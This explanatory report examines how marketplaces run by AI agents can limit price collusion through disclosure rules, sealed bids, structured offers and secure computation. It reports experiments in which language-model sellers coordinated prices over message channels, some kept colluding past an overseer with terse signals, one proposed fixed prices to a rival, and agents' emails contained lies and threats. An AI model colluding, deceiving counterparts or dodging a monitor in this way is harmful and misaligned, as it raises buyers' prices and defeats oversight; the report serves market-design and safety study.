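In health-care guidance from the 1990s, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs if a third party ran it and the data was more than three months old. Each published figure also had to combine data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%, and had to prevent anyone from identifying an individual provider's data. Companies in other industries also used these conditions as a rough guide to exchanging data safely. Both agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023.

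The evidence partly supports that decision. Denmark's concrete prices rose after the government began publishing figures that were typically three months old, though those figures would not have met the US conditions because they showed each plant's prices separately. Even a 12-month delay in publishing prices would stop five glove suppliers from using them to police a cartel only if the suppliers valued profit a year from now at less than 80% of profit today. A delay alone is therefore weak protection, and RealPage's settlement sensibly does more than impose one.

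Three other sets of rules draw the line in different places:

| Rules | Scope | Treatment of competitors' data |
|---|---|---|
| California's amendment to its antitrust law, in force since January 2026 | Any industry | Covers shared pricing algorithms that use public or non-public data, but only if they form part of an unlawful agreement or somebody coerces a user into adopting the recommended price |
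| New York's rental law, in force since December 2025 | Rental housing | Bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly following rent recommendations from software that combines several landlords' data, public or not |
| The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors | Any industry | Treat exchange through a shared algorithm as a possible infringement, with no general age at which data becomes safe |

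The European guidelines also have a stricter test of what counts as public. Data is genuinely public only if customers can get it as easily and cheaply as competitors can. A costly data feed that only sellers buy would probably fail this test, whereas under the Willow Bridge terms, being sold by subscription does not by itself make data non-public. The European test fits the evidence from petrol stations better, since publishing prices seems most likely to help buyers when they use the data too.

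These rules do little to stop separate agents from learning to keep prices high by watching the market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) notes that US law generally allows this. The programs in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* and those of Calvano and colleagues learned to collude from public data alone. California's law covers public data but requires an agreement or coercion, and New York's applies only to housing.

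The distinction between public and non-public data also works differently in a marketplace, because the operator decides which data is public. If it posts every losing glove bid on an open website, a supplier's agent can use those bids without relying on non-public data. A software company that collects the bids from suppliers runs a much greater legal risk if the operator keeps them secret. The operator takes on some of that risk if it uses rivals' bids to recommend a price. Ranking suppliers lower for ignoring the recommendation would be even riskier, because a court applying California's law might consider that coercion.

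## Private quotes and messages in negotiated deals

Suppliers can check on one another much less when a buyer bargains with each of them in private than when they see published results or pooled data. A supplier can agree with its rivals to charge $6 a box and then quietly offer one clinic $5.50. Secret price cuts like this have always been a danger to cartels, and Stigler noted that a publicly opened tender would expose them.

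### Three suppliers and one clinic

Suppose a clinic needs 1,000 boxes of gloves every week and asks three suppliers, A, B and C, for quotes. The gloves cost each supplier $4 a box, and the clinic will pay up to $6. It gives the whole order to the cheapest supplier and picks at random if quotes tie. If all three quote $6, each makes a $2,000 profit about one week in three, or $667 a week on average.

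**Quotes visible to all.** If suppliers can revise their quotes until the clinic chooses, B gains nothing by quoting $5.99, because A and C see the quote and match it. If quotes are final and the marketplace publishes them afterwards, B earns nearly $2,000 once by quoting $5.99, then faces competition from the next week on. In that case, B keeps to $6 if its discount factor δ is at least 0.67.

**Quotes visible only to the clinic.** A and C learn almost nothing from losing one order, since each expects to lose two weeks in three anyway. Suppose they start a price war only when one of them has lost eight orders in a row. If nobody cheats, a given supplier has a 4% chance of losing any particular eight. B can now take eight orders before anyone responds, so the condition for delayed price feeds applies with a delay of eight weeks:

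δ⁸ ≥ 1 − 1/3, or δ ≥ 0.95.

Even this makes collusion look easier than it is. Each supplier would lose eight times in a row by chance about once every 74 weeks, triggering a false alarm. B could also undercut only every other week, which would still win it two thirds of the orders and double its average profit, and it would take longer to get caught. Very patient suppliers could probably still collude at a lower profit, though, as with delayed price feeds.

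The protection also depends on the clinic picking one winner when quotes tie. If it split tied orders, as the daily glove auction does, a seller who received no order would know at once that a rival had undercut it.

### When the buyer shows a quote around

A clinic's agent that holds B's quote of $5.50 can show it to A and C and ask for $5.40. That may save money on this order, but A and C learn that B cheated, and B may lose the order after risking a price war to get it. B then has less reason to offer a discount next time. The clinic would do better in the long run if its agent kept quotes private, but an agent instructed to get the lowest price on each order will probably share them.

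Any buyer can tell A that a rival offered $5.40, and A can ignore the claim, but a quote signed by the marketplace is harder to ignore because it proves that the rival made the offer.

Two laboratory studies of ordinary competition, not cartels, suggest that being able to prove rivals' offers doesn't help buyers much. In *A Comparison of Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations*, Thomas and Wilson (2002) had a buyer play sellers off against one another without being able to prove what rivals had offered. Prices were about the same as in first-price auctions when there were four sellers, and higher than in those auctions when there were two. In *Verifiable Offers and the Relationship Between Auctions and Multilateral Negotiations*, Thomas and Wilson (2005) let the buyer prove its best offer. Prices were lower than in second-price auctions but higher than in the earlier negotiations without proof,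 though the comparison with the earlier negotiations is weaker because it uses separate experiments. An operator that gives buyers quotes they can forward as proof may be helping suppliers watch each other while doing little for buyers.

### Promises to match

A promise to match any lower quote can protect a high price, even though it sounds good for buyers. Suppose all three suppliers quote $6 and promise to match. B cuts its quote to $5.50, and the clinic's agent takes it to A and C, which match. B still wins one time in three, but at the lower price, so its average earnings fall from $667 to $500. Any cut leaves B worse off this week, so the suppliers have a reason to keep the price high even if they don't care about future profits. They also don't need to watch each other, because the clinic reports every cut when it claims the match.

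The promise has to be general. If only A made it, B could quote $5.99, share the business with A and earn about $995.

With human buyers, B might still gain from a price cut because many people never claim the matching price. An agent can claim it in seconds, so these promises would probably discourage price cuts more in an agent marketplace. Some agents may also match without promising to, as GPT-5.2 did almost dollar for dollar when Tran and Yu forced its rival to cut prices. An operator can't easily ban matching itself, though it can ban the promises.

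### What Project Deal did and didn't test

The best-known trial of bargaining between agents is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). For a week in December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The agents took turns, in random order, posting free-text listings, offers and counteroffers with no set protocol in a Slack channel. So an agent selling a bike could presumably read what other sellers were asking and what buyers had offered. It couldn't see other people's instructions, which included the lowest price they would accept.

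This was a poor setting for a cartel. Most items were one-offs, such as a broken folding bike, so their sellers had few rivals to collude with. Nobody sold the same thing week after week, so sellers had little chance to punish a rival's price cut. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't make the market "especially competitive or adversarial", and all the agents were versions of Claude. The absence of reported cartels is therefore very weak evidence that visible offers are safe.

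Anthropic ran four copies of the market and varied the model in two of them. Opus 4.5, the larger model, sold a bike for $65, while Haiku 4.5, the smaller one, sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. If principals can't tell when their agent has done badly in a private deal, they probably can't tell when they have paid a cartel's price. The four-copy design could also test disclosure if several agents were given identical stock for a few months, with offers public in half the copies and private in the rest.

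### Sellers that can message each other

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues gave sellers a much better opportunity to collude. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. Each agent could trade one lot per round, and everyone saw all bids, asks and trades. In most sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to the other sellers. The models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025.

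| Condition | Sellers' asking prices | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | Not above $90 after the first 10 rounds | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | Above $90, and closer together over time | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | Lower and more spread out | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | Well above $90 | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | Well above $90 | $96.16 | $450 |

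Messages raised asking prices but don't appear to have raised sellers' profits. The figures imply that sellers sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots with messages and 79 without, because buyers refused to pay the asking prices. The profit estimates are very imprecise, with only ten sessions per condition in this comparison.

The overseer was another model that read the messages. Sellers were warned about it, and if it found blatant collusion, they were limited to five characters per message from then on. Prices fell, although some sellers kept colluding with messages such as "wait". The test doesn't separate the effect of the warning from that of the limit. Neither had much effect once the prompt included a message from the CEO threatening to decommission agents with thin margins.

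In a separate test with both kinds of buyer, the average trade price was $91.44 when all the sellers used GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all used Claude, and $89.37 when three used GPT-4.1 and two used Claude. The mixed group made the most profit, $638, compared with $603 for the GPT-4.1 group and $536 for the Claude group, so mixing models didn't clearly protect buyers.

In the market Agrawal and colleagues studied, five lots are for sale and five buyers want one each, so every price between $80 and $100 clears the market. They treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value, but a seller that already sells its one lot at $96 gains nothing by undercutting. Cahyono made this point after running a small pilot in the same market with GPT-6-Luna, a 2026 model, including seller messages and pressure from the CEO. All five sellers asked the same price every hour, but only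 one of five sessions was trading above $92 after 20 hours. When Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories and removed their messages, they read the public record of trades and matched the prices in it. Uniform prices in this market therefore don't depend on messages, at least once there is a record to copy.

Agents can also ask for too much without colluding. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, ran one-off double auctions with three buyers and three sellers that could not communicate. When prompts revealed everyone's exact costs and values, instead of only their order, sellers asked for higher markups over cost with all ten models. Many trades failed, and the gains from trade fell from 95% to 64% of the maximum with Claude Opus 5.5. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) similarly found that double auctions among language-model agents settle at the competitive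 price less reliably than auctions among people.

The agents' messages are clearer evidence of intent. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three sellers that used a message channel to coordinate prices without being prompted to, as the agents in Anthropic's pricing game did over a private channel. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 private emails between agents running rival vending machines, across 13 models and 20 simulated years. The agents could see each other's prices, and their instructions didn't mention collusion. In one email, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a rival that they both charge $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water.

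Collusive emails were fairly rare. About 12.6% of the emails contained lies, manipulation, threats or collusion, and about a fifth of those, roughly 70 emails, were collusive. Li and colleagues counted proposals to collude whether or not anyone acted on them, so the count doesn't show how much customers overpaid.

### Replacing free text with structured offers

The easiest step for an operator is to carry no messages between sellers. This can prevent some useful cooperation, since the vending agents also used email to pool orders and meet suppliers' minimums. But the glove suppliers have little to discuss that would help the hospitals.

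Messages between buyers and sellers are harder to give up. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes sealed-bid markets in which 2025 models used an optional chat to agree on price floors and take turns. When the experimenters blocked chat between sellers, some sellers coordinated with a buyer instead. One of them, a DeepSeek agent, arranged trades with a buyer below the other sellers' price floor. The model that graded the chats rated this 9 out of 10 for illegality, but it is the kind of secret price cut that breaks a cartel. An operator that blocked all such conversations could protect the floor. The greater risk is a buyer's agent that passes one seller's messages on to another.

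The operator could instead limit buyers and sellers to structured offers, with fields for price, quantity and delivery date and buttons to accept or reject. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured what negotiators lose under such a limit by having nine models bargain over a quantity and a payment, with and without accompanying messages.

| | With messages | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|
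| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of possible gains achieved | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| The same, strongest models | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| The same, weakest models | 91.0% | 87.7% |
| Average rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |

The loss is small, and almost zero for the strongest models. Removing messages also changed how buyers and sellers split the gains for some models. The buyers' share rose from 42% to 51% with GPT-5-mini and fell with two of Google's models, while five of the nine models showed no clear change. An operator therefore can't assume that structured offers are neutral between buyers and sellers.

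Other results are mixed. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), agents did slightly worse when they saw the other side's wording as well as its structured cues. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), small models acting as buyers with numbers alone opened at the bottom of the range, while people still settled near the middle.

These tests probably understate the harm to complicated purchases, because their terms fit easily into numbers. A hospital that wants thicker gloves for one ward and late delivery on Fridays needs somewhere to write that. Erdogan and colleagues found that longer conversations helped most when agents knew little about each other. Going from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's gains by 31 percentage points when each agent knew only its own preferences, but by 3 points when each knew everything.

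A form that asks each side to rank what it cares about can replace some of that conversation. In trades of two goods, GPT-6 Sol agents achieved 98% of the possible gains when they saw each other's rankings and 91% when they saw exact values, which they used to push for a larger share. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with exact values, and so did almost every model in trades of ten goods. Rankings are a reasonable default for simple orders because a seller can use them to decide what to offer without learning the most the buyer would pay.

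Whatever format the messages take, the negotiation should allow several rounds. Comola and Fafchamps (2021), in *Experimental Evidence on Semi-structured Bargaining with Private Information*, found that people closed twice as many deals when they could bargain freely with several partners at once as they did in a sealed-bid auction. Fixed message fields leave agents less room for covert signals, but don't eliminate it.

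### Channels outside the platform

The operator controls only its own channels, but agents may also have email accounts, and their principals can phone each other. If the operator removes messages from the marketplace, suppliers that want to collude may move to a channel it can't read. The experiments on double auctions and vending machines gave sellers a single channel, so they don't show how often agents would switch.

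Outside channels are better for making an agreement than for checking it. Suppose the glove suppliers agree by email to quote the clinic $6. If quotes are private, A has only B's word that B did so. B's word may be unreliable. About 65% of the problematic emails in the vending simulation contained false statements, mostly about payments and deliveries. B could prove what it quoted by forwarding a signed copy, so the operator should keep the authoritative record itself and confirm it only to the buyer, an auditor or a court. Suppliers could still share screenshots, but a cheating agent could fake one.

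## Hiding bids from the operator and from shared software vendors

Sealed bids are hidden from rivals, but the operator can read them, and so can any software company or agency that prepares them. If an operator keeps the only reliable record of everyone's bids, participants have to trust it not to misuse the bids.

The operator's simplest abuse is to invent a rival bid. In a second-price auction, it can tell a bidder who offered $100 that the next-highest bid was $99, and the bidder can't check. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower.

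An operator can also leak the best bid to a favoured bidder in time for it to respond, which directly helps a cartel. If somebody at the marketplace had told dealer A about B's $21,000 bid before the sealed scanner auction closed, A could have outbid B and saved the ring.

Finally, an operator that sells its own bidding service can give that service information that independent bidders lack. Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*, found that search platforms can use their superior information to raise revenue at independent advertisers' expense, and showed why platforms prefer selling a bidding service to selling the data. Hiding rivals' bids can raise revenue even without such a service, as it did in the search auction that Decarolis and colleagues simulated. An operator that says it hides data to prevent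 collusion may be right, but it may also have a financial interest in hiding it.

### Auctions an operator has no reason to rig

Akbarpour and Li imagine an auctioneer who telephones bidders one at a time. The auctioneer can lie to each bidder about the others, as long as what that bidder hears, wins and pays is consistent with an honest auction. They call an auction credible if no such lie would raise the auctioneer's expected profit.

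A second-price auction fails this test, but a first-price auction passes because the winner pays its own bid, which invented bids can't change. An ascending auction with the right minimum price also passes, because an auctioneer who invents bids to push the price up risks losing the real bidder.

Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions, the first-price auction is the only credible sealed format that maximises revenue. The ascending auction is essentially the only credible auction in which bidders have a best strategy that doesn't depend on what others do. Bidding rings are stable in ascending auctions, so an operator worried about both collusion and its own reputation has good reason to choose sealed first-price bidding.

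The result assumes that everyone knows the right minimum price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even a first-price auction can fail if the minimum depends on the seller's private cost. In the paper's example, two bidders each value an item at $1 or $2, with equal probability. A seller with no cost should set a minimum of $1, and a bidder with the higher value then bids $1.67. A seller with a cost of 70 cents should set a minimum of $2.

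Suppose the seller has no cost and the first bidder offers $1.67. The seller can tell the second bidder that the minimum is $2. The second bidder pays $2 half the time, and otherwise the seller takes the $1.67, so the seller earns $1.83 on average. Bidders who expect this trick will bid less from the start.

Announcing the minimum solves the problem, but in the glove market this would mean announcing the hospitals' $6 limit, which would give suppliers an obvious price to collude on. The operator could instead keep the limit secret and use it only to reject offers above it. Banchio and colleagues find that a first-price auction can be credible with this kind of secret limit, at some cost in profit. That cost may be worth paying when there are few suppliers.

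### What each format reveals

Gao and Tang (2026), in *Private From Whom?*, compare what auction formats reveal when the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately.

| Format | What the auctioneer learns | What a losing bidder learns | What the winner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed first-price | Every bid | Somebody bid more | The others bid less |
| Descending | The winning bid, and that the others would have paid less | The exact winning bid | The others would have paid less |
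| Sealed second-price | Every bid | Somebody bid more | The second-highest bid |
| Ascending | Every losing bidder's limit, but not the winner's | Somebody was willing to pay more | The second-highest bidder's limit |

The ascending auction is better for privacy than the sealed second-price auction because it hides the winner's limit from the auctioneer without telling bidders anything extra. Choosing between the first-price and descending auctions is harder. In a descending auction, the auctioneer can stop once a bidder accepts the price, and so never learns what the others would have paid. But when the questions stop, the others can tell that somebody accepted at that price. To hide this from them, the auctioneer would have to keep asking questions, and would then learn their bids.

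Gao and Tang prove that this conflict arises in a wide range of auctions unless the operator uses cryptography, randomisation or a trusted outsider. For preventing collusion, letting the operator see the bids is usually better than letting rivals see them. Gao and Tang cite work by Bergemann and Hörner on repeated auctions, in which disclosing more than the minimum made an inefficient, low-revenue outcome possible. Sealed first-price bidding is therefore suited to preventing collusion, but the operator sees every bid and could leak it.

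### When leaking pays

*Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel, 2026) studies this temptation on Ethereum, a blockchain where specialist firms bid to decide what goes into the next block of transactions. Fast bidders can still bid after slower ones have finished, and the seller can show the fast bidders proof of the slower bidders' bids.

A seller in a first-price auction with one fast bidder does better by keeping the slow bids secret. If the fast bidder knew the best slow bid, it would match that bid, because ties go to the fast bidder in the model. Without that knowledge, it will sometimes bid more than it needs to.

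When there are two or more fast bidders, the seller leaks slow bidders' bids to them. Suppose two fast bidders and one slow one each have a value for the item that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and the slow bidder has bid $60. If everyone expects bids to stay secret, each fast bidder offers two thirds of its value, and the seller can expect about $60.60. If the seller shows both fast bidders the $60 bid, its expected revenue rises to about $62.10 by Mazorra and colleagues' formula, because the fast bidders now know they have to beat $60 as well as each other.

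The seller would rather hide a low bid. But if it reveals only high bids, fast bidders take silence to mean that the slow bid was low, and they offer less. The seller then gains by revealing somewhat lower bids too, and the same reasoning repeats until it no longer keeps bids secret.

Fast bidders win more often and earn more when the seller leaks bids. Under standard assumptions, the seller does best if it can commit in advance to revealing nothing. An honest operator therefore has a reason to want technology that prevents it from leaking bids, especially if some agents can respond much faster than others.

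### Commit, then reveal

One option is to keep bids unreadable until it is too late to change them:

1. Each supplier's agent combines its price with a long random number and runs both through a hash function, which turns them into a short digital fingerprint. It sends only the fingerprint before the deadline.
2. At the deadline, the operator publishes all the fingerprints, which fixes the set of bids.
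3. Each agent then discloses its price and random number. Anyone who receives them can recompute the fingerprint and check that the price hasn't changed.
4. The operator awards the order to the lowest valid offer.

Without the random number, the operator could compute the fingerprint of each of the 201 whole-cent prices from $4 to $6 and look for a match.

Cryptographic commitments prevent useful leaks before the deadline, but the bids still become visible afterwards. If agents reveal them to everybody, a cartel gets a complete record of what each supplier bid. The operator could receive the bids privately and let an auditor check the result, but suppliers could still prove their bids to one another by sharing the random numbers used in their commitments.

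Agents may also refuse to disclose a bid. A supplier registered under two names could commit to bids of $5.00 and $5.90, wait for its rivals to disclose theirs, and disclose only the $5.90 bid if that is enough to win. It would gain 90 cents a box, or $9,000 on a day's order. To deter this, the operator would need to take a deposit of more than $9,000 and keep it if the supplier doesn't disclose both bids.

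### Finding the price without reading the bids

Secure multiparty computation goes further by letting several computers calculate an auction's result without any of them seeing the bids. Denmark used it in 2008 to reallocate contracts for growing sugar beets. According to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, several thousand farmers held contracts to supply Danisco, the country's only sugar producer. In the auction, each bidder listed how much they would buy or sell at every possible price, and the system calculated the price at which supply equalled demand. A farmer's bids could reveal how profitable their beets were, which would help Danisco in later negotiations.

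In a simplified example of how computers can add up bids they can't read, one farmer wants 5 tons at a certain price and another wants 2. The first picks a random step of 3 and sends 8, 11 and 14 to three computers, one number to each. These are 5 plus one, two and three steps. The second picks a random step of 4 and sends 6, 10 and 14 in the same way. Each computer adds its two numbers, giving totals of 14, 21 and 28. The totals rise in steps of 7, so subtracting one step from the first gives the combined demand of 7 tons, although no computer received the 5 or the 2.

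Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one computer's numbers reveal nothing about a bid. Similar methods can compare total demand with total supply without revealing either. The computers can then try different prices until supply and demand balance.

Three institutions took part in the Danish calculation, and the method relied on most of them being honest, according to *The Crypto-democracy and the Trustworthy* (2014). In the example above, any two computers could combine their numbers to work out a farmer's bid. A glove marketplace should therefore choose institutions with little reason to collude, such as the operator, a hospital association and an independent auditor.

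The calculation covered about 2,400 bids. The computers then decrypted the final price and the list of buyers and sellers, according to Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008). Those results can still reveal something about the bids. *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions* (2020) measures this kind of leak in auctions where the sale price is always one of the submitted bids. *McFIL* (2023) models colluding participants in the sugar-beet auction, who can combine their knowledge of their own bids with the published price. If four of five glove suppliers colluded and none of them won, they would know without any such analysis that the published price was the fifth supplier's bid.

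An operator that uses secure computation still has to decide how much of the result to disclose. The computers running the computation could send each bidder an accurate minimum bid to win, without letting the operator inflate it. The operator could still enter fake bids, but it couldn't place them just behind the winner's bid because it wouldn't know that bid.

In a survey reported in Partisia's *World's First Commercial Use of Multi-Party Computation*, 78% of the farmers surveyed said confidentiality was important and 86% were satisfied with it. The researchers co-founded Partisia, so the company has an interest in presenting the auction as a success, but the auction did run every year until 2015. The event took about half an hour, which would be fine for a daily glove order but too slow for ad slots sold in a fraction of a second. Gao and Tang add that bidders have to understand or trust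 the cryptography for such an auction to work.

### One agency, several bidders

Encrypting a bid doesn't hide it from a company that sets it on the bidder's behalf. Many advertisers use agencies to bid for them, and one agency may represent several competitors in the same auction. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) models how such an agency would bid to maximise its clients' total profit.

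In the main example, five advertisers value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and four ad slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. The format is again the generalised second-price auction, where each winner pays the next-highest bid. When the advertisers bid independently, the platform earns $96.

Now suppose an agency represents the $5 and $3 advertisers. It lowers the $3 advertiser's bid from $2.30 to just above $1.60, the next bid down. The $3 advertiser keeps the same slot at the same price. The independent $4 advertiser pays the $3 advertiser's bid, so its slot now costs less. It therefore has less reason to compete for the top slot and lowers its own bid from $3.15 to $2.80, which is the price the agency's $5 client pays. The $5 client and the independent advertiser each save $7, and the platform's revenue falls to $82.

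The platform might not be able to detect this. If the agency uses only bids that could have come from independent advertisers, revenue still falls to $86. Revenue also falls to $86 in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, a format used by Facebook in which each bidder pays for the value others lose because of it. An agency representing everyone except the $3 advertiser could reduce revenue to $60 while keeping its bids plausible. Splitting clients between rival agencies helps in some cases, but in others it leaves no stable set of bids.

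The model assumes that the bidders know one another's values, which makes coordination easier than it is in practice. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) provides evidence from nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions held between 2014 and 2017. Agencies were involved in about 75% of the ad slots sold, and most agencies belonged to one of seven networks. The study used mergers between agencies to separate the effect of concentration from changes in a keyword's popularity, because the mergers were too large to have been caused by conditions in any one keyword market.

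The average increase in concentration after a merger reduced Google's revenue by about 11%. Prices per click fell, but greater concentration was not associated with fewer keywords or searches. This is consistent with coordinated bidding, but agencies could also have lowered prices by targeting ads better or by having each client bid only on its own brand name. The estimate also excludes any steps Google may have taken later to recover the revenue.

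### Keeping targeting data from an agency

An agency can also coordinate by entering only its strongest client. If three advertisers value an ad at $3, $2 and $1, the winner of a second-price auction normally pays $2. An agency representing the first two can leave out the $2 advertiser and pay $1.

To do this, the agency has to know which client is strongest. Choi and Sayedi (2023), in *Agency Bidding in Online Advertising*, give the example of an agency that represents a men's shoe brand and a women's shoe brand. A unisex brand bids for itself. When a man searches for shoes, an agency that knows his gender enters the men's brand, which wins and pays an expected $1. If the platform hides his gender, the agency enters the women's brand because it bids more per click. That brand loses because men rarely click on its ads, and the unisex brand wins and pays an expected 40 cents.

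Hiding the data costs the platform 60 cents in this case, but it also makes the agency less useful to its clients. Some clients may leave and bid for themselves, and the agency may enter several clients in the auction when it can't tell which is strongest. In the published version, *Agency Market Power and Information Disclosure in Online Advertising*, withholding data is profitable for the platform when the data has little value for matching ads to people. When the data is more valuable, the platform earns more by disclosing it, even though this allows some coordination.

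### When rivals' agents come from one provider

The same problem can arise in the glove market. Suppose the gloves cost supplier A $4.00 a box, B $4.20 and C $4.60, and the suppliers know one another's costs. If they bid separately in a sealed first-price auction, A wins by asking just under $4.20. If one company writes the bids for A and B, it can keep B out and have A ask just under $4.60. The hospitals then pay about $4,000 more a day for 10,000 boxes.

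The first-price format doesn't break up this arrangement, because B can't cheat when the same company writes both bids. The company also doesn't need past prices or bidders' names to monitor its clients. B has little reason to leave, since it would lose to A anyway.

Sharing a provider doesn't always have this effect, because a provider that gives each agent separate instructions, memory and data can't coordinate their bids in this way. An operator should therefore ask who controls each agent's bidding, what data its provider combines across clients, and whether the provider earns more when its clients' total profit rises. If one company optimises several suppliers' bids together, the operator should count them as one bidder. It will need contracts and audits to enforce this, because the bids alone may look competitive.

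The law may not help because, as Decarolis and Rovigatti note, agencies are independent companies and so can generally choose their clients' bids lawfully. This could become unlawful if clients agreed to use the same agency to coordinate, as in the hub-and-spoke arrangement alleged in the RealPage case.

Withholding details of an order could make coordination harder, but it has the same drawback as in advertising. Suppose supplier A can deliver cheaply to one hospital and supplier B to another. A provider that doesn't know the destination might enter both suppliers, or enter only the wrong one and leave the hospital paying more.

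Platforms may also try to bypass agencies by offering bidding tools directly to the agencies' clients. In an American Economic Association summary of his work, Decarolis warns that this could help platforms preserve their monopoly power. A marketplace operator that offers such a tool should at least prevent it from reading other suppliers' sealed bids.

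## What hiding information costs in efficiency and oversight

Honest bidders, buyers and investigators also use much of the information that helps a cartel. An operator can avoid some of the harm of hiding it by showing it only to buyers or only to regulators, but that doesn't work when bidders need it.

### Bidders who are unsure what an item is worth

Suppose two dealers want to buy the hospital's used scanner and resell it. Each inspects it and estimates its resale price, and the scanner will resell for the average of the two estimates. The dealer with the higher estimate tends to win, so winning suggests that the dealer's estimate was too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, and sensible dealers allow for it by bidding less.

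*A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) showed that open bidding makes bidders less cautious when they are unsure what an item is worth. A bidder in an ascending auction can see when its rivals drop out and infer something about their estimates. On average, ascending auctions therefore raise at least as much revenue as second-price auctions, which raise at least as much as first-price auctions.

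Suppose each dealer's estimate is the sum of two amounts, each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. Both dealers notice the same first amount, but each finds its own second amount. The scanner resells for $100,000 on average.

| Format | How each dealer bids | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending or second-price | Up to its own estimate | $83,300 |
| Sealed first-price | Two thirds of its estimate | $77,800 |

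In the ascending auction, a dealer can safely stay in until the price reaches its own estimate. If its rival drops out at $70,000, the rival's estimate was $70,000 and the dealer's own is higher, so the average of the two must be above $70,000.

The sealed auction brings in 6.7% less than the ascending auction because its price depends only on the winner's estimate. The ascending auction's price depends on the loser's estimate, which tends to be high when the winner's is high, so a dealer with a high estimate expects to pay more and keeps less of the gain. This effect is called the linkage principle. If the two estimates were statistically independent, both formats would bring in the same amount on average.

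The dealers gain the money the hospital loses, and the scanner is worth the same whichever dealer gets it. The bidders in Milgrom and Weber's model also don't collude. A ring of dealers that bought the scanner for its $20,000 minimum would cost the hospital far more than the $5,500 it gains from open bidding.

Most real auctions combine shared uncertainty like this with differences in how much each bidder values the item, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020). Glove suppliers know their costs fairly well, so the hospitals lose little in this respect by using sealed bids. The loss could be larger for roadworks, where nobody knows how hard the digging will be.

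Showing the bids only to buyers or regulators leaves the bidders just as uncertain, but the operator can give all bidders better facts about the item. Milgrom and Weber found that publishing expert appraisals raises the expected price in all of these formats. Oklahoma began releasing its own cost estimates for highway projects in 2000. *The impact of public information on bidding in highway procurement auctions* (De Silva, Dunne and colleagues, 2008) compares Oklahoma with Texas, which released such estimates throughout. Average bids fell in Oklahoma relative to Texas, and fell more for projects with greater shared uncertainty about costs.

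The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2025) nevertheless advise buyers not to publish their reference price, the price they expect to pay. A cartel could aim its bids at that price, as the glove suppliers could aim theirs at the hospitals' $6 limit. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the soil tests and quantities behind an estimate but not the total.

Vague information can also make auctions among language-model agents less efficient. *InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) ran second-price auctions among ten GPT-4o agents. When the auctioneer gave high-value bidders only a rough idea of what the item was worth to them, the item more often went to an agent that valued it less. Giving low-value bidders a rough idea did little harm, since they would rarely have won anyway.

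### When the wrong bidder wins

In a first-price auction, bidders offer less than an item is worth to them, and some lower their bids more than others. The item can then go to someone who values it less than a losing bidder does.

Suppose a scanner is worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to a small dealer and anything from $0 to $200,000 to a large one, with every value equally likely. Each dealer knows only its own value. Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, give a solution for cases like this. With all amounts in units of $100,000, a dealer that bids *b* must have a value of

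small dealer: 8*b* / (4 + 3*b*²)

large dealer: 8*b* / (4 − 3*b*²).

A bid of $50,000 therefore comes from either a small dealer that values the scanner at about $84,000 or a large dealer that values it at about $123,000. The large dealer bids further below its value because its rival is usually weaker. If the scanner is worth $110,000 to the large dealer, it bids about $46,000 and loses to the small dealer's bid of $50,000.

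By these formulas, the wrong dealer wins one auction in 12. The mistakes are usually small, so they waste only 1.9% of the value the auction could create. The seller still earns more than in a second-price auction, $45,900 on average compared with $41,700, because the small dealer's bids put more pressure on the large one. An operator that judged the format by revenue would therefore miss the lost value.

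In procurement, the equivalent mistake is giving an order to a supplier with higher costs. This can't happen when suppliers have identical costs, as the five in the glove market do. When costs differ, it can happen even if the buyer or a regulator sees the bids, because the suppliers still have to guess what their rivals will ask. A second-price auction would prevent it, but would also protect a bidding ring from being undercut by its own members, a protection that sealed first-price bidding removes.

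### Finding good combinations

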